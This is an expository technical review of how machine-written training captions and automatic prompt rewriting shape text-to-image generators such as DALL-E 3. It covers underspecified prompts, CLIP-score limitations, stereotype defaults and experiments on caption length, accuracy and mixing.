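# Training Captions, Rewritten Prompts and User Intent in Image Generation

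## What a short prompt leaves open and what fills it in

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Prompts are often only a few words long, but every picture has a viewpoint, lighting, and a colour and size for each object. The user does not specify most of these details.

Two practices now supply many of the details that a short prompt leaves out. Developers train generators on long machine-written descriptions of the training images. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes this method for OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3. A language model, called the rewriter, also often lengthens the user's prompt before the generator receives it. The reasons for both practices depend on how a generator connects text with pictures.

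### Training on captions, drawing from prompts

Image generation models are trained on a very large set of images, each paired with a text caption. For images collected from the web, the caption is usually the alt text, which a web page attaches to an image for people and programs that cannot see it.

Most leading generators are diffusion models, and Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, give a compact account of how these work. An encoder compresses the training image into a smaller array of numbers, z₀. The training program then mixes in random noise ε:

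$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

Here t sets how much of the image remains. A neural network receives the noisy array z_t, t and the caption c, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that estimate. When there is little noise, the network can estimate it mostly from the image itself. When there is a lot, the caption is the best remaining clue to the original image, so the network learns which visual features tend to go with which words.

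To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The prompt now goes in where the caption went during training. In the basic procedure, the network was never trained on requests, so it processes the prompt as if it were the caption of an existing image. The output is a sample of the images that such a caption might accompany.

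This matters because captions and prompts are different kinds of text, written in different situations. A caption writer can see the picture, and usually so can the reader, so there is no point in mentioning what is obvious. Betker and colleagues note that human-written captions tend to omit details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any lettering in the image. Alt text may not describe the image at all. In one of their examples, the alt text for a picture of a white bathtub reads "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Even captions meant to be thorough have large gaps. *DetailMaster* (2025) compared two collections of detailed human descriptions with a fuller list of attributes for the same images, and found that the descriptions lacked 93% of the characters' locations and 60% of scene attributes such as background and lighting.

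Things mentioned in a caption generally appear in the picture. A prompt is written before the picture exists, and may mention things that should not appear in it. Image generators seem to treat prompts like captions in this respect. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) measured how often they draw something that a prompt mentions without asking to see it. The rate was 0.60 when the wording negated the thing's existence, 0.51 when the thing was only in somebody's mind, and 0.28 when it was part of a figure of speech.

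Sheer length makes a difference too. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, trained a generator exclusively on long captions and tested it on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects and their attributes. It scored 0.17. Repeating each prompt twelve times over raised the score to 0.49, although repetition adds no information at all, and having a language model expand the prompts into paragraphs raised it to 0.73. A good part of the failure therefore lay in the form of the text. (Zeng and colleagues themselves warn that GenEval may track human judgement poorly, but the comparison is between versions of the same prompts.)

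Developers can close the gap between training captions and user prompts by changing either one, but the two approaches are not interchangeable. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) argues that developers should design captions around what users are likely to ask for, because a generator is unlikely to learn an ability that its captions never describe, and rewriting prompts afterwards cannot add it.

### Underspecification

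A prompt is underspecified when many different images would satisfy it. Even very long prompts are underspecified in this sense, so the useful questions are how much a prompt leaves open and what kinds of detail it leaves open. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) traces the problem to three sources.

- The words may have more than one reading. In "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", either animal could be on the skateboard, or both.
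- The text may omit things that the scene has to contain. A monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut with. If a man is counting money in a car, the country determines what the banknotes look like and which side the steering wheel is on.
- Any picture needs decisions about picture-making (photograph or woodcut, which lens, what angle) that descriptions of scenes rarely mention.

The text of a short prompt does not show what the user wants for the details it leaves out. Suppose three people type "a wedding cake". The first is a baker who wants a picture of the dark chocolate cake she sells but did not think to say so. The second needs something to fill a corner of a slide, and any cake will do. The third is planning a wedding and hopes the picture will give him ideas.

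The baker had a detail in mind but didn't state it, so the system can get it wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, calls this "pragmatic underspecification", meaning that the user assumes the model will infer the intent. The paper cites a dataset of repeated attempts with the commercial generator Midjourney, in which prompts grew longer and more complex as the interaction went on, and interprets this as users spelling out what they had first expected the system to understand. That is plausible for the baker, but the man planning a wedding would also write longer prompts as he found out what he liked. We therefore can't tell from a log of lengthening prompts whether a user had a wish all along or formed it after seeing the first picture.

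For the person with the slide, a guess does no harm. The man planning a wedding doesn't yet have a preference to guess, and the first cake he sees may well influence what he ends up wanting. Undecided users like him are easy to leave out of an experiment. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses a language model to play the user. The model is given a complete description of the desired image, answers questions from it, and replies that it has no preference about anything the description doesn't cover. This setup covers the baker and the person with the slide, but not users who need to see an image before they know what they want.

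### The cat, the otter and the scarf

OpenAI's current developer documentation includes an example of prompt rewriting. The sample request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". A language model automatically revises the request "for improved performance" and passes the revised prompt to the image generator. The software returns the revised text in a separate field. The sample is an illustration with a placeholder identifier, so it shows the kind of change to expect but not how often such changes happen.

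The revised prompt keeps the cat, the hug and the otter, and adds the sentence "The otter is wearing an orange scarf." In the original, the scarf could grammatically belong to the otter or the cat, or even be what the cat hugs with, the same ambiguity as with the skateboard. Most readers would probably give the scarf to the otter because "otter" is the nearer noun, and the plainer sentence leaves the generator one less thing to get wrong. If the user meant the cat, the rewriter has made a mistake that the user can point to.

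The revised prompt then adds, "Both animals are cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style." This is prompt expansion, rewriting that adds detail the user did not state. The addition isn't arbitrary, since a hug suggests affection, but it doesn't resolve an ambiguity in the request. If the user wanted a deadpan wildlife photograph or a grim woodcut for a book of fables, the prompt now asks for the wrong style, even though the system didn't misread anything they wrote.

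The revised prompt also leaves much for the generator to fill in. It specifies a mood, but not whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing, where the animals are, or how the light falls.

### Two places where details come from

The division of labour fits in one line. Write r(c | prompt) for the probability that the rewriter turns the prompt into the text c, and g(image | c) for the probability that the generator produces a given image from that text. Then

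$$p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} r(c \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot g(\text{image} \mid c)$$

The sum runs over every text the rewriter might produce. The formula assumes that the generator receives only c. If a product also passes on reference images, both factors depend on them too.

Suppose the rewriter gives the scarf to the otter in 90% of its outputs and to the cat in the other 10%. Suppose also that the generator draws the scarf on the animal specified in the rewritten prompt 95% of the time and on the other animal 5% of the time. The otter then wears the scarf in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of images. Almost all of that preference for the otter comes from r.

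If the rewriter is switched off, r puts all its probability on the verbatim prompt, and the sum in the formula reduces to g(image | prompt). The generator still has to place the scarf, and given the ambiguous sentence it might put it on the otter in 60% of images. That 60% is no more neutral than the 86%, because it reflects whatever the training pairs made likely. Unlike a revised prompt, the generator's placement of the scarf also leaves no text to inspect.

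In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) study how an image generator fills in details that the prompt leaves out. "A photo of flowers", for example, doesn't specify a colour, shape or background, so the model derives them from the random starting noise and from patterns in its training data. The researchers generated images from vague prompts, labelled them with a classifier, and tested which layers of the network let a simple linear model predict the labels. The predictions were better just after the layers that relate parts of the image to one another than after the layers that bring in the text. Unstated details therefore seem to take shape in a somewhat different part of the network from stated ones.

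They also take shape at different times. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the generator's internal activations partway through. With the prompt "capital letter a", for instance, one question was what colour the letter would be. At step 6 of 28, answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were already nearly as good as they would get, whereas answers about textures, clothing and colours improved a good deal later on. (A poor answer at step 6 doesn't prove that the detail was still open, since the language model may have failed to read it.)

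When a prompt leaves an attribute open, the generator fills in its default, which can be much the same from image to image. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of doctors drawn as men in white coats and wedding cakes that are always tall, tiered and white. It classes any attribute that the prompt does not imply as a hallucination. That seems too broad, because a cake must have some colour, so every picture of one would count. The problem is better described as the repetition of the same unrequested detail across images. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, measured this for social stereotypes, without using a prompt rewriter. On prompts that left the relevant attribute unstated, the generator Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. These rates do not apply to prompts in general, because the researchers selected 1,831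 of 4,705 scenes for Qwen-Image's tendency to draw the stereotype in them. Before that selection, about a third of the scenes leaned that way. Stating the attribute does not always help. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every image the researchers sampled.

No setting of r therefore leaves the picture free of assumptions. Even a "verbatim" prompt can reach the model with added wording. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reproduces the default instructions built into several generators, and Qwen-Image's is to describe the image's colours, shapes, sizes, textures and spatial relationships. That wording stays alongside the user's own even when the user turns off the separate rewriter. A developer can still try to keep r modest. The rewriter instruction in *Lens* (2026) allows "reasonable visual details" but forbids new important objects and changes of meaning.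 The scarf sentence is debatable under this rule because it picks one of several meanings, and I doubt that two readers would agree on whether "heartwarming" is a reasonable visual detail.

### Stand-ins for what the user wanted

People who build or test image generators want the picture to match the user's intent, which is everything the user wants from it, including wishes left unstated or not yet formed. Nobody can measure intent directly, so they operationalise it by choosing something measurable to stand in for it. Three common choices are the user's literal words, an expanded description, and the user's later approval.

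If images are judged by the prompt's literal words, an image passes if it contains what the prompt mentions. Betker and colleagues applied this standard by having a vision-capable language model grade images against the original short prompts and telling it to ignore extra objects. An image with a scarf on the cat or the otter passes, whether or not it is heartwarming. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss a much stricter version, in which the image should stay as vague as the text, for example by blurring the surroundings, using a stick figure or showing a person facing away. They concede that some ambiguities, such as the one about the skateboard, may have no visual equivalent.

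An expanded description gives the grader more to check. In a different test in the same paper, Betker and colleagues showed human raters the full expanded caption and asked which of two images corresponded to it better. By that standard, the scarf on the cat is an error, and a sober photograph of the two animals loses marks for lacking warmth, even if the user wanted a sober one. Prompt following, the extent to which an image shows what a text describes, depends on which text the grader is given. The expanded description represents the user's intent only to the extent that the user would endorse what the rewriter added.

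Later approval, where the user keeps an image or picks it over another, is the only one of the three that can reflect a preference formed on seeing the picture. It requires the actual user, but evaluations often use other people instead. For their style comparison, Betker and colleagues asked raters to imagine using an image tool and choose the picture they would prefer to see, without showing them the caption, so the results measure which picture strangers like. Approval also depends on which images the user was shown. A user who keeps the heartwarming otter may have wanted it from the start, or may have settled for it after four attempts.

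## Recaptioning the training images: the DALL-E 3 procedure

Recaptioning means replacing or supplementing the captions of a training set with new ones from a captioner, a model that writes captions for images. The idea is older than DALL-E 3. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which introduced the generator Parti, mentions that for one large image collection, the training program switched at random between the original labels and machine-written captions. In 2023 Betker and colleagues went further by training on long descriptions and measuring the effect. According to Zeng and colleagues, most text-to-image models since then have used synthetic captions.

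### Why the original captions were a problem

Image generators at the time often ignored words in a detailed prompt or attached them to the wrong object. Betker and colleagues suspected that the training captions were the cause. A generator can hardly learn to draw three pendant lights from captions that never count lights, and it learns even less from alt text like the plumbing advertisement. The paper's other samples include "is he finished...just about!" for a photograph of an iron on a quilt and "23 (19 of 30) 1200" for a jar of rhubarb.

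Such alt text may still serve its purpose. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023), who developed nearly the same method at Google at the same time, point out in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* that web accessibility guidelines call for alt text to convey an image's meaning and intent, which may not require a literal description. A reader of the page may need only the name of the person in a photograph, but the name gives a generator no information about the person's clothes, pose or surroundings.

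### Building the captioner

A captioner works much like an ordinary language model, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The difference is that each prediction also depends on an image i. For a caption t made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training adjusts the parameters Θ to maximise

$$L(t, i) = \sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{j-k}, \ldots, t_{j-1};\; F(i);\; \Theta)$$

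Here k is the number of earlier tokens that the model can use. Without F(i), this is the usual language-model objective. (The published formula has one more term, z_j, which the paper leaves undefined.)

F(i) is a compressed version of the image, used because predicting text from many thousands of raw pixel values would be inefficient. It comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training moved the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart.

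For the captioner's main training, Betker and colleagues followed Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, who train a single model on two tasks at once. One task is to match each image with its own caption among the others in the batch, and the other is to predict the caption token by token. The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{Con}} L_{\text{Con}} + \lambda_{\text{Cap}} L_{\text{Cap}}$$

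Writing a caption for an image requires more detail than matching the image to text, which mostly requires the gist. Yu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that more vectors help on tasks that depend on particular regions of an image, so they used 256 vectors per image for captioning and one for matching. Betker and colleagues do not give the number of vectors in F(i). If F(i) is a single summary vector, the captioner would have had little information about where things are in the image.

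The captioner that came out of this training was competent but left out details, much as the human captions in its training data did. The team corrected this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of examples of the desired output. They did it twice, starting from the same base captioner:

- Captions describing only the main subject produced a captioner for "short synthetic captions". Its caption for the bathtub picture is "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor."
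- Long captions produced a captioner for "descriptive synthetic captions", or dense captions, which also cover surroundings, background, visible text, style and colour. The dense caption for the same bathtub runs to 75 words and takes in three pendant lights, a window and a potted plant.

The team then ran both captioners on every image in the training set.

### Mixing the human captions back in

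OpenAI had dense synthetic captions for every image but kept some human ones because generators pick up accidental regularities in their training text. Betker and colleagues write that if every training caption began with a space, the generator would not work properly on prompts without one. A captioner's output may have many such regularities, such as always ending with a full stop or starting with "a", and some would be hard to notice. All the synthetic captions printed in the paper are in lower case. Human captions vary in these respects, so including some exposes the generator to text closer to what people type.

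The mixing happens during training. Each time an image comes up, the program picks its synthetic caption with a fixed probability ρ, the blending ratio, and its human caption otherwise. If ℓ is the generator's error on one image–caption pair, the average error that training reduces for image i is

$$\rho\,\ell(i, t_{\text{synthetic}}) + (1-\rho)\,\ell(i, t_{\text{human}})$$

For DALL-E 3 itself, OpenAI set ρ to 0.95. An image sampled twenty times then appears with its human caption once on average, and about 36% of such images never appear with it.

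### The CLIP score

To compare captions as training material, the team needed an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. They used the CLIP score, which is the cosine of the angle between the CLIP embedding of the image, z_i, and that of the text, z_t, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{z_i \cdot z_t}{\lVert z_i \rVert \, \lVert z_t \rVert}$$

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure in *CLIPScore* for the reverse purpose, judging captions for existing images. They multiply the cosine by 2.5 and set negative values to zero, so a score of 27 in the DALL-E 3 paper would be 0.675 on their scale. They generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so scores near 40 in the DALL-E 3 paper are at the top of the practical range, and a one-point difference is larger than it looks.

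CLIPScore agrees fairly well with human judgments of short captions. In one test by Hessel and colleagues, its rank correlation with expert ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.31 for BLEU-4, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with human captions. For long captions, *SPECS* (2025) cites a lower correlation for CLIPScore (0.17) than for BLEU-4 (0.27).

Part of the reason is that CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, and with punctuation the 75-word bathtub caption exceeds that limit, so its end is left out. Even within the limit, later words have less effect. *Long-CLIP* (2024) measured how often CLIP found the right image as captions got longer, and found little improvement beyond 20 tokens. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put one to five copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of two-sentence descriptions. The copies added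 no information and the text still fitted, but retrieval got worse in every CLIP-style model they tested. The bathtub picture's score would therefore depend heavily on whether there is a white bathtub in a bathroom and much less on the pendant lights.

The CLIP score is also unreliable for the details it does register. When *SPECS* added a correct detail to a caption, CLIP's measure of similarity between the caption and the image rose in only 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) warns that an image with the right objects in the wrong arrangement can still score highly. Arrangement is a large part of what Betker and colleagues meant by prompt following, so their experiments measure only part of the ability they set out to improve.

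### What the experiments found

The experiments were ablations, in which the models differed in only one respect. All were diffusion models of the same design, trained on the same images at 256 pixels for 500,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or about a billion training samples each. Betker and colleagues then generated 50,000 images from each model, using captions from an evaluation set, and averaged their CLIP scores.

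The main comparison had three models: one trained only on human captions, one on 95% short synthetic captions, and one on 95% dense synthetic captions. When the team scored the images against human captions, both models trained on synthetic captions were slightly ahead of the model trained on human captions, and all the scores were roughly between 26 and 27. When the team used dense captions instead, the same two models were markedly ahead, with scores from about 31 to 33.5. The paper gives these results as curves, without a table of final values.

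Even the model trained on human captions scored several points higher when the team used dense captions for scoring. Betker and colleagues take this as support for the view that synthetic captions are more closely tied to their images. That seems right about the captions, since no image can closely match a caption like "23 (19 of 30) 1200". But the rise from 26 to 31 reflects the change in scoring captions, and only the gaps between models scored with the same captions are evidence about training.

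Those gaps may also be biased, because the captioner wrote its captions from CLIP embeddings. The captions therefore probably favour features that CLIP represents well, and CLIP then did the scoring. The experiment by Segalis and colleagues is a useful check because it used human raters instead of CLIP. They fine-tuned two copies of the open generator Stable Diffusion on the same 10 million photos, one with the alt text and one with captions from their own captioner. The raters then marked which images followed their prompts. On everyday scenes, the success rate was 29% before fine-tuning, 33% with alt text and 48% with the new captions.

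The team trained a second set of models on blends with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% dense captions, but dropped the 65% model midway because it did much worse than the others. Among the rest, a higher share of dense captions always gave a higher score against human captions, though the scores only ranged from about 29.1 to 29.8. In the first comparison, a model trained on 95% dense captions and also scored against human captions stayed near 27. Betker and colleagues do not explain the difference, so scores from the two graphs shouldn't be compared.

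These results give only limited support for the choice of 95%. It was the highest share tested, and no model was trained on dense captions alone. The argument about accidental regularities is a reasonable case for keeping 5% human text, but the experiments don't show that keeping it helped.

The paper's best-known numbers come from the finished DALL-E 3. On one benchmark of whether each object has the right colour, it scored 81%, against 59% for DALL-E 2 and 62% for Stable Diffusion XL. In a footnote, the team cautions against attributing such differences to captions. DALL-E 3 was larger than the models in the ablations and had several other improvements that the team lacked the time and computing power to test separately. The ablations are therefore better evidence of what recaptioning contributes than the benchmark table is.

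### "No downside", and why the prompts had to grow

Betker and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that "there is no downside to using synthetic captions". Later in the paper, they write that a model trained on a very high share of dense captions adapts to long, highly descriptive text. Generators tend to do badly on text unlike their training data, so such a model works best when used "exclusively" with highly descriptive captions. That seems like a downside for a product whose users type short prompts such as "a wedding cake".

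The two statements are partly compatible. A model trained on dense captions could do better than its predecessor on short text and better still on long text. DALL-E 3's results are consistent with this, since it had a CLIP score of 32.0 on short human captions, compared with 31.4 for DALL-E 2, although the footnote's caution applies here too. If so, short prompts don't use the model's full ability, but it still does no worse on them than its predecessor.

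However, the evidence for that reading is thin. The paper specifies which captions the team used for scoring in the first comparison, but doesn't make clear whether the images scored against human captions were also generated from them. If the generator received dense captions in both cases, the comparison never tested short text. The human captions also came from an image dataset, not from requests typed by users. The CLIP score could easily miss a wrong count or a swapped colour.

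Zeng and colleagues later ran a more direct test. They trained six models on different mixtures of long and short captions, all machine-written so that authorship stayed the same. On GenEval's short prompts, the model trained only on long captions scored 0.17, while the one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. The model trained on 80% long captions scored 0.26, so a minority of short captions helped only modestly. When a language model expanded the prompts first, the order reversed, with the long-caption model scoring 0.73 and the short-caption model 0.60. At least for these models, training on long captions hurt performance on short prompts, but expanding the prompts more than made up for it.

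DALL-E 3's mixture may add a further problem, because short prompts resemble the rarest and least reliable part of the training text. With 95% dense captions, almost the only short texts in training are the human captions in the other 5%. In an ablation-sized run, these account for about 51 million samples out of a billion, including the plumbing advertisement and the caption about the rhubarb. Betker and colleagues did not test whether short prompts are affected in this way, but the resemblance follows from how they mixed the captions.

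Recaptioning creates a need for prompt expansion. A generator trained on dense captions learns to follow detailed text but is less prepared for the short prompts that people type, so those prompts have to be lengthened first. Betker and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to do this. Padding a prompt without adding content helps only partly, as the experiment with repeated prompts showed, so GPT-4 has to add details that the user didn't supply. Some of these details are there because the generator works better with long text, whether or not the user cares about them. The baker who typed "a wedding cake" gets a sentence about tiers and icing partly because of how OpenAI captioned its training images.

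A developer could accept a weaker generator in exchange for less dependence on prompt expansion. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, a model trained on only 20% long captions scored 0.47 on the short prompts, with no loss in performance. Expanding the prompts raised its score to 0.67, which is 0.06 below the best result.

### How the captioner's faults reach the generator

The generator learns what words mean from the captioner's use of them, including its mistakes. Suppose that a set of photographs shows a cat and a dog, with the cat on the left in half of them, and that the captioner names the correct side 80% of the time. The cat is then on the left in 80% of the images captioned "cat on the left". A generator that learned these pairs perfectly would put the cat on the left in 80% of its pictures when asked to, and more training on the same captions would not improve on that. If the captioner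 picked the side at random, the word "left" would carry no information about the cat's position.

Betker and colleagues report this kind of fault in DALL-E 3, which handles phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind" unreliably. They attribute this to the captioner, which is also unreliable in describing where objects are. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by correcting the captions and retraining. The human captions in the mixture are unlikely to have made up for the captioner's errors, since they tend to omit positions.

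Given a botanical drawing, the captioner often invented a genus and species, even when the correct name was printed on the drawing. With birds, it either invented a species or left it out. DALL-E 3 is also unreliable when a prompt names a particular species, and the paper gives the plant *Arum dioscoridis* as an example of a failure. Recaptioning may have discarded good information here, because alt text often names a picture's subject correctly even though it is poor at describing what the picture looks like. In one sample from Segalis and colleagues, the alt text for a photograph of a motorcycle identifies it as a 2013 Ducati Monster and then ends with an advertisement for bedroom furniture. Their captioner's short version is "A green benelli motorcycle", which drops the furniture but also changes the manufacturer. At least one of the two names is wrong, and the alt text is more likely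 to be right because it gives a year and model.

Captioners have improved since DALL-E 3. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a rate of invented details about 44 percentage points lower than in an earlier large recaptioned dataset.

The captioner's strengths also carry over to DALL-E 3. The team took particular care that its captions included prominent words visible in an image, and they credit this for DALL-E 3's ability to draw lettering. The lettering often has missing or extra characters, and they suspect the network that encodes the prompt is the cause.

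The paper's sample captions are full of evaluative wording, which it does not list among the captioner's faults. The bathroom is "luxurious", with a "serene and relaxing ambiance", and the pendant lights add "a touch of sophistication". The quilt has "a vintage feel" and the rhubarb "a beautiful contrast" of colours. The last caption also describes the rhubarb as "waiting to be pickled", whereas the short caption for the same picture calls the contents of the jar rhubarb liqueur. Other captioners also produce evaluative wording. For example, a caption that Lavoie and colleagues reproduce from a widely used machine-written set describes "a serene moment at a zoo" with "three majestic giraffes".

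Describing a bathroom as "serene" isn't exactly an error, as naming the wrong species would be. But if the captioner applies the word to most tidy bathrooms, the generator learns to associate serenity with pendant lights and potted plants, and a user who asks for a serene bathroom may get one that looks like a showroom. Prompts that don't mention mood can also be affected. Plain text becomes less typical of the training captions, so a rewriter that imitates those captions may add mood words, much as the one in OpenAI's documentation added "heartwarming" to the cat and the otter. The three sample captions make this likely, but they are too few to establish how common such wording was in the full training set, and the paper doesn't measure its effect on the images.

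### What OpenAI did not disclose

The fine-tuning captions probably influenced the wording a good deal, since they were meant to teach the captioner how to describe a picture. Betker and colleagues do not disclose who wrote them, how many there were or what instructions the writers had. It isn't clear whether the writers were people. The paper also omits the captioner's size and any measurement of how often its captions were wrong, and it expressly leaves out how OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 itself. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the source of the images and their captions only as "a combination of publicly available and licensed sources".

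Segalis and colleagues gave more detail about their captioner than OpenAI did. Human raters captioned only 100 images, once with the instruction "Describe what you see in each image using 1-2 detailed sentences" and once in a single short sentence. The researchers fine-tuned the captioner on these captions for 300 steps, then used it to relabel all 10 million photos. On a random sample, raters gave its long captions an average of 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness and completeness, compared with 2.9 for the alt text. The captions are much plainer than OpenAI's. The longer one for the motorcycle describes its colours and the black background, but not its appeal.

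A hundred examples and a one-line instruction were enough to set the style of millions of captions, and anyone can check that style against the instruction. With DALL-E 3, an outsider can't tell whether "luxurious" came from the people who wrote the fine-tuning captions, from the instructions they were given, or from sales copy in the web text that the captioner was first trained on.

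## Choosing caption length, accuracy and the mix with human text

Anyone recaptioning a dataset has to decide which captioner to use, how long its captions should be, how many to write for each image, and how much of the original text to keep. Betker and colleagues compared short captions with dense ones and tried a few mixes of synthetic and original captions, all at least 65% synthetic. Two later groups explored more of these choices while holding the images constant. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) describes runs that all started from the same early version of Stable Diffusion and used the same million images in the same order, so only the captions differed. Zeng and colleagues trained models from scratch on ImageNet-22K, which has 13.7 million images, for the captioning experiments behind their 2026 model i1.

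### Caption length

Brack and colleagues tested how a model trained on captions of one length handles prompts of another. They took 1,085 short prompts and had GPT-4o write three longer versions of each, keeping the subject the same. They generated ten images per prompt and used automatic scores for how attractive the images were, how well they matched the prompt, and how much images from the same prompt differed.

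They first compared the original web captions with dense captions of about 60 words, written by the captioner InternVL2-76B. The model trained on dense captions matched prompts better at every prompt length, but the one trained on web captions produced the most attractive images, even though both had trained on the same pictures. Brack and colleagues suggest that matching prompts and producing attractive images compete. With vague captions, the network learns mostly from the general look of the images, while detailed captions make it use its limited capacity to link words to things. If so, the tradeoff should be smaller in a larger model, but they did not train one.

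Another possible explanation is that Stable Diffusion had already been trained on short web captions, so the model that continued with them did not have to adapt to a new style. The others had little time to adapt, because training lasted fewer than 2,000 steps (four passes over a million images, at 2,048 images per step) and the learning rate was still rising for the first 1,000. Brack and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounder but expect its effect to be small.

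When given very short prompts, the model trained on dense captions also tended to draw generic grey backgrounds, and its images for a prompt such as "fog rolling into New York City" looked much alike. Brack and colleagues attribute this to training on captions that describe every aspect of an image, so the model falls back on generic choices when a prompt leaves out details.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of the training images have a plain background, and the captioner mentions 20% of the plain backgrounds but 95% of the others. About 64% of the captions that don't mention a background then belong to images with a plain one (0.08 out of 0.125). If human writers instead mention the background 20% of the time regardless of what it looks like, the figure is 10%. The more thorough the captions are, the more a generator can learn from an omission. A generator trained on dense captions may therefore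 treat "a wedding cake" as a request for a plain background, which the user probably didn't intend.

Varying caption length removed much of the problem. Brack and colleagues trained models on captions limited to 5, 20, 40 or 60 words, and another on captions of random length. The random-length model followed prompts best on their main measure, recovered much of the lost attractiveness, and lost less variety than the models trained on longer captions. On a second benchmark, GenAI-Bench, it scored slightly below the 60-word model, averaging 0.650 against 0.658, while the model trained on web captions averaged 0.602. The gap between the first two means little because scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. Random lengths therefore look like a safe choice, though not clearly a better one for prompt following.

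Zeng and colleagues instead recommend training only on long captions and having a language model expand the prompts. Their GenEval results also support mixing, however. A model trained on 60% long captions did as well on expanded prompts as one trained only on long captions, and it scored 0.37 on the original short prompts, compared with 0.17 for the long-only model. They report the mixtures only for GenEval, so short captions may lower scores on benchmarks with more detailed prompts. But a developer who expects some users to turn the rewriter off has good reason to try a mixture first.

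The idea of mixing goes back to RECAP, the 2023 recaptioning method of Segalis and colleagues. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. Further training on alt text barely changed Stable Diffusion's FID, from 17.87 to 17.53. Training on short synthetic captions lowered it to 14.85, but raised the share of images containing the requested objects only from 80.8% to 82.0%. Long captions raised that share to 86.2%, with an FID of 15.61. An equal mix of short and long captions matched the best result on each measure, with an FID of 14.84 and a share of 86.2%. The method's 48% success rate with human raters also came from this mix, after longer training.

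"Long" means different things in these experiments. Segalis and colleagues' long captions average 21 words, about a third of the limit Brack and colleagues set for dense captions, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a whole paragraph. So a developer can borrow the idea of mixing lengths from any of them, but should be wary of copying a specific percentage.

### One caption or several for each image

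A captioner can describe the same picture several times, so that the generator sees different wording on each pass. Zeng and colleagues compared one caption per image with five, using the captioner Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They scored the models on DPG-Bench, which has long, detailed prompts, and PRISM-Bench, which also takes the look of the image into account. With five captions, the PRISM score rose from 50.8 to 51.9 and the DPG score slipped from 83.72 to 83.56. (A third benchmark, for lettering, went from 0.007 to 0.010, but ImageNet-22K has so few images with text that neither model could write.)

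Those gains are small and reported without margins of error. Extra captions mattered more when Zeng and colleagues used fewer images. With five captions per image, training on 0.4 million images worked nearly as well as training on the full 13.7 million, and performance dropped substantially only at 0.1 million.

Brack and colleagues found no such benefit. When they gave each training image a new caption on every pass, the generated images became slightly more attractive but matched their prompts less well. They also tested a smaller set of about 66,000 training images, repeated 15 times, and found that fresh captions made no difference.

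The amount of repetition may explain the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 million samples, so each image in their 0.4-million set came up about 640 times. A model trained on the same image and caption 640 times can memorize the pairing, which is much less likely after 15 times. Several captions per image are therefore most useful when the dataset is small and the training run is long.

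For the final i1 model, Zeng and colleagues generated five captions per image for eight of their datasets, two per image for the largest, and one per image for the other two, because their computing power was limited. Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) had earlier mixed synthetic captions with human text in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, using either the alt text or one of five synthetic captions with equal chance. Picking one of the five at random worked better than always using the highest-scoring one.

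A simpler way to vary the wording is to raise the captioner's sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely. Brack and colleagues raised it to 1.5, which slightly improved the look and variety of the images without harming their match with the prompt. When they had the captioner write as one of 20 characters, including a poet, a chef and a tour guide, the model followed prompts less well. It scored 0.631 on GenAI-Bench, compared with 0.650 for random-length captions without the characters. The tour guide's caption for one street scene begins "Explore this charming, historic alley", which varies the wording but adds things a picture can't show.

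### Accuracy against completeness

A longer caption covers more of the image but gives the captioner more chances to be wrong. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) measured this trade-off with captions whose errors they controlled. Precision is the share of a caption that is correct, and recall is how much of the image the caption covers.

The researchers began with 8,012 images that people had described in detail, both as a whole and region by region. To vary recall, they added descriptions of up to three regions to the main caption. To vary precision, they replaced some sentences with versions that a language model had altered. The altered sentences were usually mostly right, with a few errors. They then fine-tuned the generator PixArt-α on each combination and tested whether it gave objects the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and interactions.

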